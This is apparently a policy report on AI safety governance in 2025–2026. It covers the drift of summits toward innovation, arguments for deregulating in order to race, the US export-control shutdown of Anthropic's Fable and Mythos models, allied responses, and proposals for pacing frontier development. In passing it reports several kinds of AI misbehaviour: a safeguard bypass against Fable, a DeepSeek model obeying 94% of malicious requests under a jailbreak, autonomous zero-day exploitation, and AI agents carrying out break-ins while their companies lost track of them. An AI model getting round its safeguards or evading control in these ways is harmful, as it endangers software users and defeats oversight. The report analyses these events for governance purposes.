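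The summits were also becoming broader before Trump won. France began planning an "Action Summit" on innovation, jobs and public services well before the American election. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) finds the change of focus in the summit itself as well as in Vance's speech. France had changed its position by late 2023, when it opposed binding rules for general-purpose models, though it had proposed covering them 18 months earlier. Between those two positions, investors put €105 million into the French developer Mistral. One of its co-founders, the former digital minister Cédric O, warned that the EU's AI Act could kill the company.

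Other forums changed similarly. In 2023 the G7 countries wrote a voluntary code asking developers to test for biological threats, but their June 2025 statement on AI doesn't contain the word "safety". NATO decided to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need and to accept more risk in buying them. Kraus attributes part of this change to lobbying and money, as AI companies could now show large revenues and satisfied customers. The United States belongs to both organisations and influences what they publish, so these examples aren't independent of American policy. But some European governments clearly had their own reasons to talk less about risk.

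Comparing work that needed the United States with work that didn't helps separate these causes. If governments had simply lost interest in AI safety, both should have declined. But the other members of the network ran larger tests in 2025 than in 2024, Britain and Canada signed an agreement between their institutes, Britain and China held their first dialogue on AI, and the *International AI Safety Report* continued. The decline was mostly in work that American officials had led. This supports the claim that the change in US policy slowed cooperation, at least on testing. It doesn't show that the market-led part of that policy was responsible, and a year is a short time to judge institutions that can run for a while on existing budgets and staff.

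### Three premises behind deregulating to win

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, attributes governments' avoidance of commitments to what Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country has to give up safety oversight to win the AI race. A government that believes this will reject limits at home, and it will reject them even more firmly in a treaty, because a treaty is harder to undo. The paper considers whether deregulation would make the country that tries it safer, and leaves aside whether the race is real or desirable. Deregulation would make that country safer only if three premises all hold.

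The first is that a burst of speed has to produce a lead that rivals can't quickly erase. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a popular ranking in which users choose between two anonymous answers. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. On a mathematics test, the gap fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI and nearly twelve times as much private investment. Abiri attributes the convergence to falling costs, published research, open models and staff who change jobs.

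These figures exaggerate the convergence somewhat, because a gap has to shrink once both models are close to full marks. But the lead was still small in 2026, and Abiri is probably right that deregulation alone won't produce a lasting one. Data from 2024 can't rule out, though, that AI will speed up AI research enough for a lead of a few months to grow, which could make the premise true.

Rapid copying also means that if followers depend heavily on the leader's ideas, a rule that slows the leader slows them too. In that case, the leader gives up less by regulating than it fears, though Abiri doesn't draw this conclusion.

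Abiri calls the second premise "low drag". The name is confusing, since the premise is that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, so removing them gives a useful gain in speed. The evidence against it comes mainly from other industries:

- The median time that the US drug regulator took to review a new medicine fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 months after Congress reformed the process from 1992 onwards. This shows that well-funded regulators work faster, but it compares two forms of regulation and not regulation with its absence.
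- Financial companies that completed a British regulatory sandbox attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. Some of that difference must come from selection, since weak companies are less likely to apply or finish.
- IBM reported that common standards for documenting data cut the time needed to clear outside data for use by 58%. IBM adopted these standards by choice, and a company will naturally choose the ones that suit it.

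China is the most relevant case, because its developers nearly caught up despite its binding rules on chatbots. However, Abiri also reports that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for roughly six months. The first two rebuttals therefore conflict, because if leads last only a few months, a six-month delay is as long as the lead itself. So the second premise is false for a duty to publish or report, which causes hardly any delay, but plausible for an approval process that takes six months.

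The third premise is that reaching the frontier first makes a country safer, even after counting the new dangers of rapid development. Abiri tests it over three periods.

In the near term, the threats are cyberattacks and AI-made propaganda. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices. Abiri recommends labels that record where a file came from, disclosure by social media platforms, and liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm. Such rules don't slow frontier research much, so a country gains little in the AI race by dropping them. But they are incomplete, because a foreign propagandist using an open model won't add the label.

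Over the next one to three years, the main worry is that models will help more people make biological weapons. Abiri's point about rapid copying weakens the case for regulation here, because if foreign developers can match an American model within months, safeguards on the American model protect people only for those months. Copying has less effect on checks on companies that make DNA to order, since a would-be attacker needs the physical material whichever country's model they use.

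The long-term danger is an AI system that nobody can control. Abiri wants rules in place before such a system exists, because a country might get no second chance. Supporters of speed reply that researchers can only learn to control advanced systems by working with them. Abiri answers that researchers already have full access to today's models and still can't prevent deception, and that testing in stages would leave room for research. The point about testing is fair, but the one about access is weaker, because researchers might understand the models even less without it.

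Abiri calls all three premises false, which goes further than the evidence. The lead does look hard to keep and many rules cost little, which is enough to undermine a general policy of deregulation. But the third premise depends on how dangerous future models are, which the two sides already disagreed about.

### Lead first, negotiate later

One defence of market-led policy is that, even if it slowed cooperation in 2025, a stronger America will get a better agreement later. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a large part of this argument. Anthropic has an interest in it, because it competes with the Chinese developers whose access to chips it wants to restrict. Its policy is only partly market-led, since it favours exports and rapid adoption among democracies but relies on strict export controls towards China.

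Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028. They would get there by stopping chip smuggling, keeping Chinese developers out of foreign data centres and preventing "distillation", in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. This lead is supposed to help international cooperation.

A lead would first give democracies leverage, because a Chinese government that is far behind would have more reason to accept terms on AI safety in return for something it wants, such as trade. It would also give democracies time to set rules and prepare for new dangers before a rival has the same abilities. Anthropic's example is Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding security flaws, which it gave only to selected partners in April 2026. With its help, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.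 Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used the flaws it found to break into American systems.

Allies are expected to follow the strongest supplier, because countries that run their economies on American AI have a reason to support American standards, and each new partner makes the group more attractive to the next. A close race would push companies to skip safety tests and make governments afraid to require them. Anthropic says only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

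The last part of the argument is that if nobody can verify that China is holding back, American restraint may let Chinese developers catch up. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that American officials gave this reason for rejecting a global pause or strict caps on frontier models. Li Gan's model of AI agreements gives this reasoning some support, since a ceiling on the leader's risk made a catastrophe more likely when the rival kept racing.

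The plan's success depends first on whether a long lead is possible. Anthropic expects Huawei to produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, yet it puts American models just "several months" ahead, a narrow gap it blames on smuggling and distillation. Abiri would call these examples of how quickly AI spreads. Anthropic and Abiri largely agree on how the lead disappears but disagree about whether a government can prevent it.

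Even if the American lead is real, it is doubtful that it gives the United States leverage over China. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and in 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused and built its own bomb. The two countries first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, when they were close to equal and could count each other's launchers by satellite. This is a single case, but it suggests that a country may prefer catching up to negotiating from behind. The chip controls that protect the American lead were also among the restrictions China complained about in Geneva, so they are an obstacle to talks. An American government with a two-year lead might also see less reason to accept limits on its own companies, and Chinese negotiators could easily predict this.

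Allies followed the United States to some extent in 2025, but this moved them away from safety rules. Kraus thinks that foreign leaders who wanted to avoid a quarrel with Trump became more reluctant to propose AI policies he disliked. Leverage over allies helps safety only if the leading country asks for safety, and the Trump administration mostly asked allies not to regulate American companies. But the EU applied its duties for general-purpose models on schedule in August 2025, despite American lobbying against the AI Act.

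A lead over China would also not affect the race among American companies. After ChatGPT came out, Google's managers declared a "code red" and Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, mainly in response to each other. If American developers skip tests because they fear losing customers to an American rival, a two-year lead over China won't slow them down, but a domestic rule that applied to all of them would.

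The worry about unverified restraint is sound for rules that slow development a lot, but not for reporting incidents, sharing test methods or publishing safety frameworks, which give a rival almost no chance to catch up. If the lack of verification is the main obstacle to an agreement, a government that delays work on inspections may use up much of its lead working out how to check compliance.

Trying to stay ahead of China doesn't require a market-led policy at home. Before Trump's policy took shape, Brundage recommended combining competition with China and safety regulation. He proposed a federal safety law to replace the differing state laws, more AI experts in government, and chip exports to authoritarian countries only if the chips carried location trackers and China agreed to checks against misuse. This plan would have given the United States something to offer in talks with China and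 a domestic rule to ask other countries to match.

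## Emergency controls on powerful models and the response of other countries (January–September 2026)

At the start of 2026 the US government was promoting exports of American AI and had no law for stopping the release of a dangerous model. By the end of June it had barred all foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, which in practice shut the models down for everyone, and had asked OpenAI to hold back its next one. Neither Congress nor the White House had prepared for this, so the episode shows what a government that puts markets first may do when it suddenly decides a product is too dangerous.

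### Claude Mythos

The change began with Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that helped the makers of Firefox fix security bugs. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* (2026) dates the announcement to 7 April. The model could find "zero-days", flaws that a software maker doesn't yet know about, in every major operating system and web browser. It could also write working attacks on them with no human help after the first instruction. This ability can help companies repair their own software, but also help criminals break into other people's.

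Unequal access to Mythos was a grievance before the US government restricted anything. Anthropic itself had decided not to sell the model openly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. They got early access so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, recalls hearing foreign diplomats complain that only American participants were included at first. In mid-June no European bank had access, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

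Anthropic was also in a dispute with the US government because it had refused to loosen contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, the first time it had done this to an American firm, according to the R Street Institute. This dispute makes it harder to judge why the government acted as it did in June.

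### A voluntary order

Because of Mythos, the White House decided it needed some way to examine new models before release. Officials first planned a review of up to 90 days. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reports that Trump put off signing the order because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China. The version he signed on 2 June cut the review period to 30 days.

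The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text of this order (number 14409). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order states that none of this authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It resembles an if-then rule, except that the threshold is secret and developers don't have to give access when a model meets it.

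The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that such a scheme leaves gaps if major developers stay out or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The threshold also depends only on cyber abilities, so a model that is mainly good at biology might never reach it.

The order has another drawback for international cooperation, because it gives the leading roles to the Treasury and to intelligence and cyber defence agencies, while the standards agency NIST only advises. NIST's testing centre, CAISI, had agreements with five frontier developers, and Tanner and colleagues find it unclear whether the new scheme will use them. CAISI is also the American member of the international network of AI safety institutes, whose other members can repeat the tests CAISI publishes but not classified ones.

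### The export controls of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of its next model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. The voluntary framework wasn't due until 1 August, so there was no agreed procedure.

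Two days after the release, Amazon and at least five other companies began calling senior officials. Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks. On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 that afternoon, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter suspended access for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

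Officials used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Export controls normally stop goods or designs from leaving a country, but American law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the letter could cover access by a foreign engineer in San Francisco. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had sent such letters to block chip sales to China, but had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

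It is doubtful that the law extends that far. Fable's users never receive the model, which stays on Anthropic's servers, and export controls have traditionally not covered remote use of software. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. An essay in the Harvard Law Review also finds nothing in the statute or the regulations that makes access an export.

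Two Democrats and two Republicans asked in a letter what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same abilities, and who would decide when to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other departments had reviewed the decision because the law didn't require it.

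### Was it an emergency?

Government officials gave two different reasons for the export controls. David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, said that a trusted company had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, that the result could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In Axios' *Scoop* on the export controls, an unnamed official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own computer systems, perhaps in a few weeks. Repairing the safeguards would solve the problem Sacks described, but it would not be quite enough if the problem was the government's own weak systems.

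Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known flaws. It argued that if the government withdrew every model with a similar weakness, nobody could release a frontier model. The company did not object to government control in principle, but complained that this order lacked a fair and transparent process. Only days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a legal power to block unsafe models.

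Later tests mostly supported Anthropic's view of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstrated attack. CAISI's researchers examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, judged both extraordinarily strong. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders also wrote that the model's abilities in this area were not exceptional, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

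Most of this evidence comes from a company that wanted its product to be available again. Kessler insisted that the government had made its own assessment, but named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments, and officials have not published any evidence of a more serious threat. The case for a worldwide shutdown therefore looks weak on the public record. However, officials did not have two weeks of test results on 12 June. Outsiders had found a bypass within three days of release, and it could have been the first of several. A short pause to investigate would have been easier to defend than an open-ended ban.

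The safety explanation is also weaker because the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar cyber abilities, and because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the occasion to celebrate having thrown Anthropic out of the Pentagon. Froman mentions another theory in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, that Anthropic had angered the White House by giving a South Korean telecoms company access to a powerful version without permission. More than one of these explanations could be true.

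### The release, and a request to OpenAI

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the order. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting the controls that Mythos 5 would remain available only to approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so other developers couldn't tell which would apply to their own models.

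The government handled OpenAI more gently. In late June, two White House offices asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request to an American company before a launch. OpenAI complied, though it said it didn't like releasing models this way. CAISI ran more tests, OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the company released the model to the public on 9 July.

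In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the GPT-5.6 release, a White House official denied that the government had approved anything, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". This was formally correct, but a week or so later Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary path. After the Fable order, OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as close to mandatory.

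The framework was ready by its August deadline, but the White House refused to publish it. American allies had also been waiting to see the rules, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, and not open models, which anyone can download. It requires the government to store the closed models securely and log who uses them. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for the advanced open models of China's Moonshot and Alibaba.

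In September, after that summer's break-ins by AI agents, the framework still had no standard for reporting incidents publicly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which reported this gap, found that companies also didn't know exactly which models the framework covered or who in government would examine them.

### Does putting off rules lead to blunter intervention?

Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that without legislation a government can only restrain AI companies through "ad hoc legal contortions". The Fable order fits this description. Export law restricts access by nationality, but an American could have exploited the weakness in Fable as easily as a foreigner. Officials needed a power to order a repair or switch off a few risky functions, but the power they used was meant for keeping technology away from foreigners. Because the company couldn't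 separate foreign users from American ones, the order also cut off Americans, including security teams that used the models for defence.

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* blames Trump's decision in January 2025 to revoke Biden's executive order. This ended the order's scheme for collecting developers' safety test results, which was meant to reveal this kind of risk. This part of the argument is weaker, because the US government and the UK AI Security Institute had both helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and Anthropic had announced the release date. Officials had plenty of information but no agreed threshold for acting on it and no measures between a phone call and a ban. Biden's order wouldn't have supplied those either, since it gave nobody the power to stop a release.

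The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets the European Commission take several measures less severe than a recall. An American agency with similar powers could have ordered Anthropic to fix Fable within a week. The agency might still have chosen a ban, especially against a company the president disliked, but Anthropic could have cited a written standard in an appeal.

Supporters of the government's approach can point to its speed, since it acted three days after Fable 5's release. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the export lawyer's argument that officials who fear a model could give foreigners dangerous cyber abilities should stop access first and settle the technical questions later. A detailed law written in 2023 might have covered the wrong danger, much as the first draft of the EU's AI Act missed language models. The administration also adjusted quickly,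 moving from a sudden ban on Fable to a limited release of GPT-5.6 two weeks later without waiting for Congress.

But emergency controls can be fast and still follow a legal framework. The Atlantic Council proposes that Congress let the government issue emergency orders against a model in use, provided the government publishes its criteria in advance, puts its findings in writing and shows them to Congress within 48 hours. An order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The 30-day limit wouldn't have shortened the nineteen-day shutdown, but the written finding might have prevented it, because the government would have had to show "broad, ongoing harm". That standard seems too strict for the worst dangers. A government that learned of a serious flaw in a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons shouldn't have to wait until someone had exploited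 the flaw.

Some of the strongest criticism came from opponents of heavy regulation. The R Street Institute, which had praised Vice President Vance's speech in Paris, called the Fable order the preclearance regime that Trump's order had ruled out ten days earlier, applied with even less process. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* argues that unexplained bans are worse than formal licensing, which it also opposes, and calls on Congress to pass a law with clear standards. Even a strict law would let companies plan ahead, which they cannot do when an order arrives unexpectedly in a letter on a Friday afternoon.

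The fast response also worked only because Fable ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. Nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it, so a government that plans to intervene late has far fewer options for controlling one.

The evidence therefore suggests that delaying legislation made this intervention blunter, mainly because it left officials without intermediate powers. But this is a single case, and the government's feud with Anthropic may explain some of the harshness. The same government responded more mildly in the OpenAI case, although it had no legislation there either.

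### How other countries reacted

The order applied equally to allied and rival governments, so British officials presumably lost access to a model whose safeguards they had just helped to test. According to Just Security, several allies were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Joint testing had survived the change in American policy in 2025, at least between Britain and the United States, but it depended on access that the US government could now end by letter.

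The shutdown led leaders elsewhere to want "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can run without another government's permission. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was "never a good idea to have one option". CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, reported that Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who used to work for Meta, said Europe couldn't keep building on technology that a foreign government could switch off overnight. The research firm Gartner called the shutdown the first time a government had blocked a model that customers were already using. That overlooks Italy's earlier ban on ChatGPT, although the ban cut off only Italy's own residents.

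Countries wanted sovereign AI before the Fable order. The EU had presented its plan to reduce dependence on foreign technology in early June, and some 46 countries were already publicly funding about 135 projects, according to Kerry. He thinks the order will speed up these efforts, and draws on his experience as acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked details of American surveillance. The Obama administration published more about its spying and added safeguards, but distrust lasted, as the collapse of Safe Harbor and its successor showed. Export bans may similarly leave suspicion after the government lifts them.

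Chinese models are the obvious alternative, because anyone can download the open ones and keep them. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that they would be "an attractive back-up" for some uses. Froman expects countries to weigh American models they might lose access to against open models, mostly Chinese, that are somewhat less capable and carry other risks. These are mainly predictions so far, and there are no figures showing that foreign customers switched after 12 June. Leicht also pointed out that no other country comes close to the United States in data centres or chips.

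The order also interfered with the administration's export programme. Companies that wanted to sell packages of American AI abroad had to apply by 30 June, while Fable was still offline. Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* that cutting off Fable showed the programme's strategy no longer mattered to decision makers. A lobbyist in the same article thought the cutoff could be a one-off and that the programme's benefits remained.

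Allied governments responded mostly by asking for access. At the G7 summit in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June, leaders discussed letting "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use the restricted American models. Lutnick promoted the idea. According to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, the leaders also asked finance officials, regulators and security experts to assess how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen praised American efforts to make AI companies release powerful models responsibly. In August it was still unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner.

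The scheme could help cooperation on safety, because countries that want the best models have a reason to accept conditions, such as protecting the models from theft or reporting misuse. Unlike a tariff on unregulated products, it lets the seller set the terms. But the United States had no public safety standard to make a condition of access. CEPA worries that access would become a privilege that Washington can grant or remove at will, with allies competing for places on the list. An ally in that position may hesitate to criticise American policy and has a strong reason to find another supplier.

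### Forums for growth and forums for safety

Governments met often about AI in 2026, but they mainly discussed who would benefit from it. The summit series that began at Bletchley as the "AI Safety Summit" was held in New Delhi in February as the "AI Impact Summit". There, according to Kerry, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios offered to help other countries achieve "strategic autonomy", an offer that seemed less credible after the Fable order. The United States also chaired the G20, a group of large economies, and made lighter regulation and new technology two of its three themes for the year.

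Tanner and colleagues describe the summer's other meetings, which the table compares.

| Forum | Members or participants | Main purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica summit, Washington, 25–26 June | 24 signatories after ten joined, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands | Secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths | Statement in favour of growth by the United States and 34 other countries |
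| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva, 6–7 July | All 193 UN member states, companies and researchers | Benefits, unequal access, safety and human rights | First report of a scientific panel; second session in May 2027 |
| World AI Conference, Shanghai, 17–20 July | 29 countries signed up to the World AI Cooperation Organization | Cooperation on innovation and development | Agreement to found the organisation, probably based in Shanghai |

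The rival American and Chinese groups both offer members benefits and impose few duties, which is why countries readily join groups like these. Pax Silica promises members reliable supplies, the Chinese organisation promises them help with development, and neither is known to limit what a frontier developer may build. At the Shanghai conference, China's planning agency published an action plan that lists "security governance" as only one of eight areas, alongside computing and open technology.

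Pax Silica also shows that allies' anger had limits. The EU and Germany joined it two weeks after the order on Fable, while most Europeans still couldn't use the model. Both evidently saw no contradiction in complaining about dependence on the United States while securing a place in its supply chains. In one of the group's projects, the US State Department is funding a system to record the origin of chips and speed up their shipment, starting with Panama's ports and customs. Reliable records of where chips go might eventually help inspectors check a limit on AI training, although that isn't the project's purpose.

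Safety got more attention at the UN, mainly from groups other than governments. Organisers collected over 1,500 written submissions in the six months before the Geneva meeting. Most groups ranked safety first, and only governments put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, computing power and institutions. The submissions aren't a representative survey, since people chose whether to write in. Still, the difference makes sense, because most of the 191 governments other than those of the United States and China have no frontier developer to regulate, and their immediate problem is getting access to the technology. The UN's scientific panel reports that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%.

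This complicates the claim that Washington's market-led policy is the main thing slowing cooperation on safety. The American delegation in Geneva was fairly junior and spoke about adoption, growth and liberty, while the EU's representative warned of a race to the bottom. But many governments would probably have put development first whatever the Americans said. The number of countries taking part also matters less than it seems to, because two countries control about 90% of the computing power. Those two discussed AI in direct talks later in the year, and an agreement between them could limit frontier development more than a declaration by the other 191.

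The UN panel, which has 40 members from all regions, warns in its first report that policymakers need scientific evidence, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. The *International AI Safety Report* describes the same "evidence dilemma", but the panel's warning is hardly independent confirmation, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads both projects. The panel also estimates that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. At that rate, capacity would grow between 11 and 64 times during the two years that a law might take to pass.

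The panel made no policy recommendations, saying they would politicise its evidence. That probably helped it keep the support of governments that disagree about regulation, but it leaves the question of when to act to the Global Dialogue, where some participants found the discussion abstract. The UN has given the panel three years to work but has mandated only one more session of the dialogue.

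## Proposals to slow development and US–China talks (May–December 2026)

The dispute over Fable ended in a private settlement between Anthropic and the Commerce Department that Congress and other governments could not build on. Over the following months, people in the AI industry proposed a more orderly approach that combined American rules for frontier developers with an agreement with China. Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026, and AI came up each time. So far the summits have required very little of either government, far less than the industry proposals would.

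### From disclosure to binding tests

Anthropic's chief executive set out the domestic half of such a plan a few days before the government restricted the company's models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei uses the Collingridge dilemma to explain why Anthropic had until then asked for little more than disclosure. In 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might one day help someone build a biological weapon, but not how the danger would appear or how to test for it. A detailed law could easily have demanded pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Amodei says Anthropic has had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance effort. The company therefore supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, which it expected to provide evidence for stricter rules.

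Amodei now thinks there is enough evidence to justify regulation, mainly because of what Mythos Preview could do to computer security. In the June essay, he asks Congress to treat frontier models like aircraft, which must pass technical tests before carrying passengers. A qualified outside body would test each model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only because of those risks, and there would be protections against political favouritism. The testers could work for a federal agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

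Disclosing first and regulating later is a sensible response to the timing problem, but the disclosure laws did little to bring about regulation. California's law had been in force for five months, but Amodei was persuaded by an ability that Anthropic found in its own model and chose to publicise, and a more secretive company might have said much less.

The June essay's international plan relies on a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other, deny them to adversaries and adopt compatible safety tests. Other countries could join later by meeting the standards. The Montreal Protocol's trade measures similarly made it costly to stay out. But most countries outside that treaty had no ozone-friendly industry to protect, whereas China is building its own chip industry so that it won't need American supplies.

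The comparison with aircraft is also imperfect. An aircraft can't do much harm until it flies, but a developer starts using a new model internally long before releasing it, including to help build the next one. A test before release comes too late to prevent harm from this internal use, and most of the proposals later in the year tried to address that problem.

### The letter on pacing

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development, in particular of AI research done by AI. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing, but doesn't yet ask anyone to slow down. It had more than 1,300 signatures by the time the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published a long report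 on pacing.

According to the Institute for Progress, the letter makes three claims without justifying any of them in detail: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that the option to pace development is a good response. The think tank finds some support for the claim about automation. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, and a simple forecast by METR, which measures AI capabilities, projects that AI will perform over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% in about the time two human researchers needed to improve it by 23%.

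It is less clear how much automation would speed up AI progress in general, and the case that it would be dangerous rests more on argument than on measurement. New attack methods might appear faster than anyone could build defences. Companies might lose track of what their models are doing, as they did in the summer's break-ins. A company whose internal models are far better than anything it sells could gain a worrying amount of power.

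The think tank proposes an if-then rule. Researchers would first work out which kinds of automated AI research are likely to cause severe harm, and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move staff and computing power to other work, such as spreading existing AI to more users or doing the safety research that would allow automation to continue. People who doubt that AI research will ever accelerate much would give up little by accepting such a rule, because they expect that nobody will cross the threshold. Choosing the threshold is difficult, and the report leaves open which activities it should cover.

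For the time being, the report recommends only policies that meet five criteria:

- They target only AI development that could do serious and irreversible harm.
- They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- They are cheap, or useful for other reasons, if the danger turns out to be small.
- They don't systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- They don't create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

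Verification meets these criteria rather well, and six of the report's 23 recommendations are about it. CAISI, the American testing centre, would lead a consortium with industry to develop and test ways of checking how others use AI chips. The consortium would run test sites for hardware, organise prize competitions and coordinate construction of a "fully verifiable" data centre. American intelligence agencies would also learn to monitor foreign computing power without permission.

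The think tank wants this work to begin before anyone decides to slow down. If an accident comes first, the public will demand action and politicians may adopt a crude measure, such as a recently proposed ban on AI data centres. The shutdown of Fable makes this worry credible. In Li Gan's model of AI agreements, cheaper monitoring made an agreement last longer, which also supports doing this work. A government that never uses the tools would lose only what it spent on them.

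### September's promises

In September, Amodei took up the idea in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay proposed three steps, later summarised in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly the same access as employees. Second, democratic governments and the industry would govern the pace of AI together. Third, the United States would seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the former chief executive of Google DeepMind, backed the call. Support from rivals has some value because Altman's and Musk's companies would presumably have to slow down too, but backing the call did not require anyone to accept a particular rule.

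The White House replied with a voluntary accord. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Trump and six AI companies signed it on 29 September, and it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not a term for systems far more capable than humans. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the government was considering giving the accord legal force.

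The accord goes further than the companies' promises at Seoul in one respect, because its audits involve someone other than the company's own safety team. Amodei also says it advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. But no law enforces its promises, and slowing development isn't among its main terms.

### A speed limit for AI that builds AI

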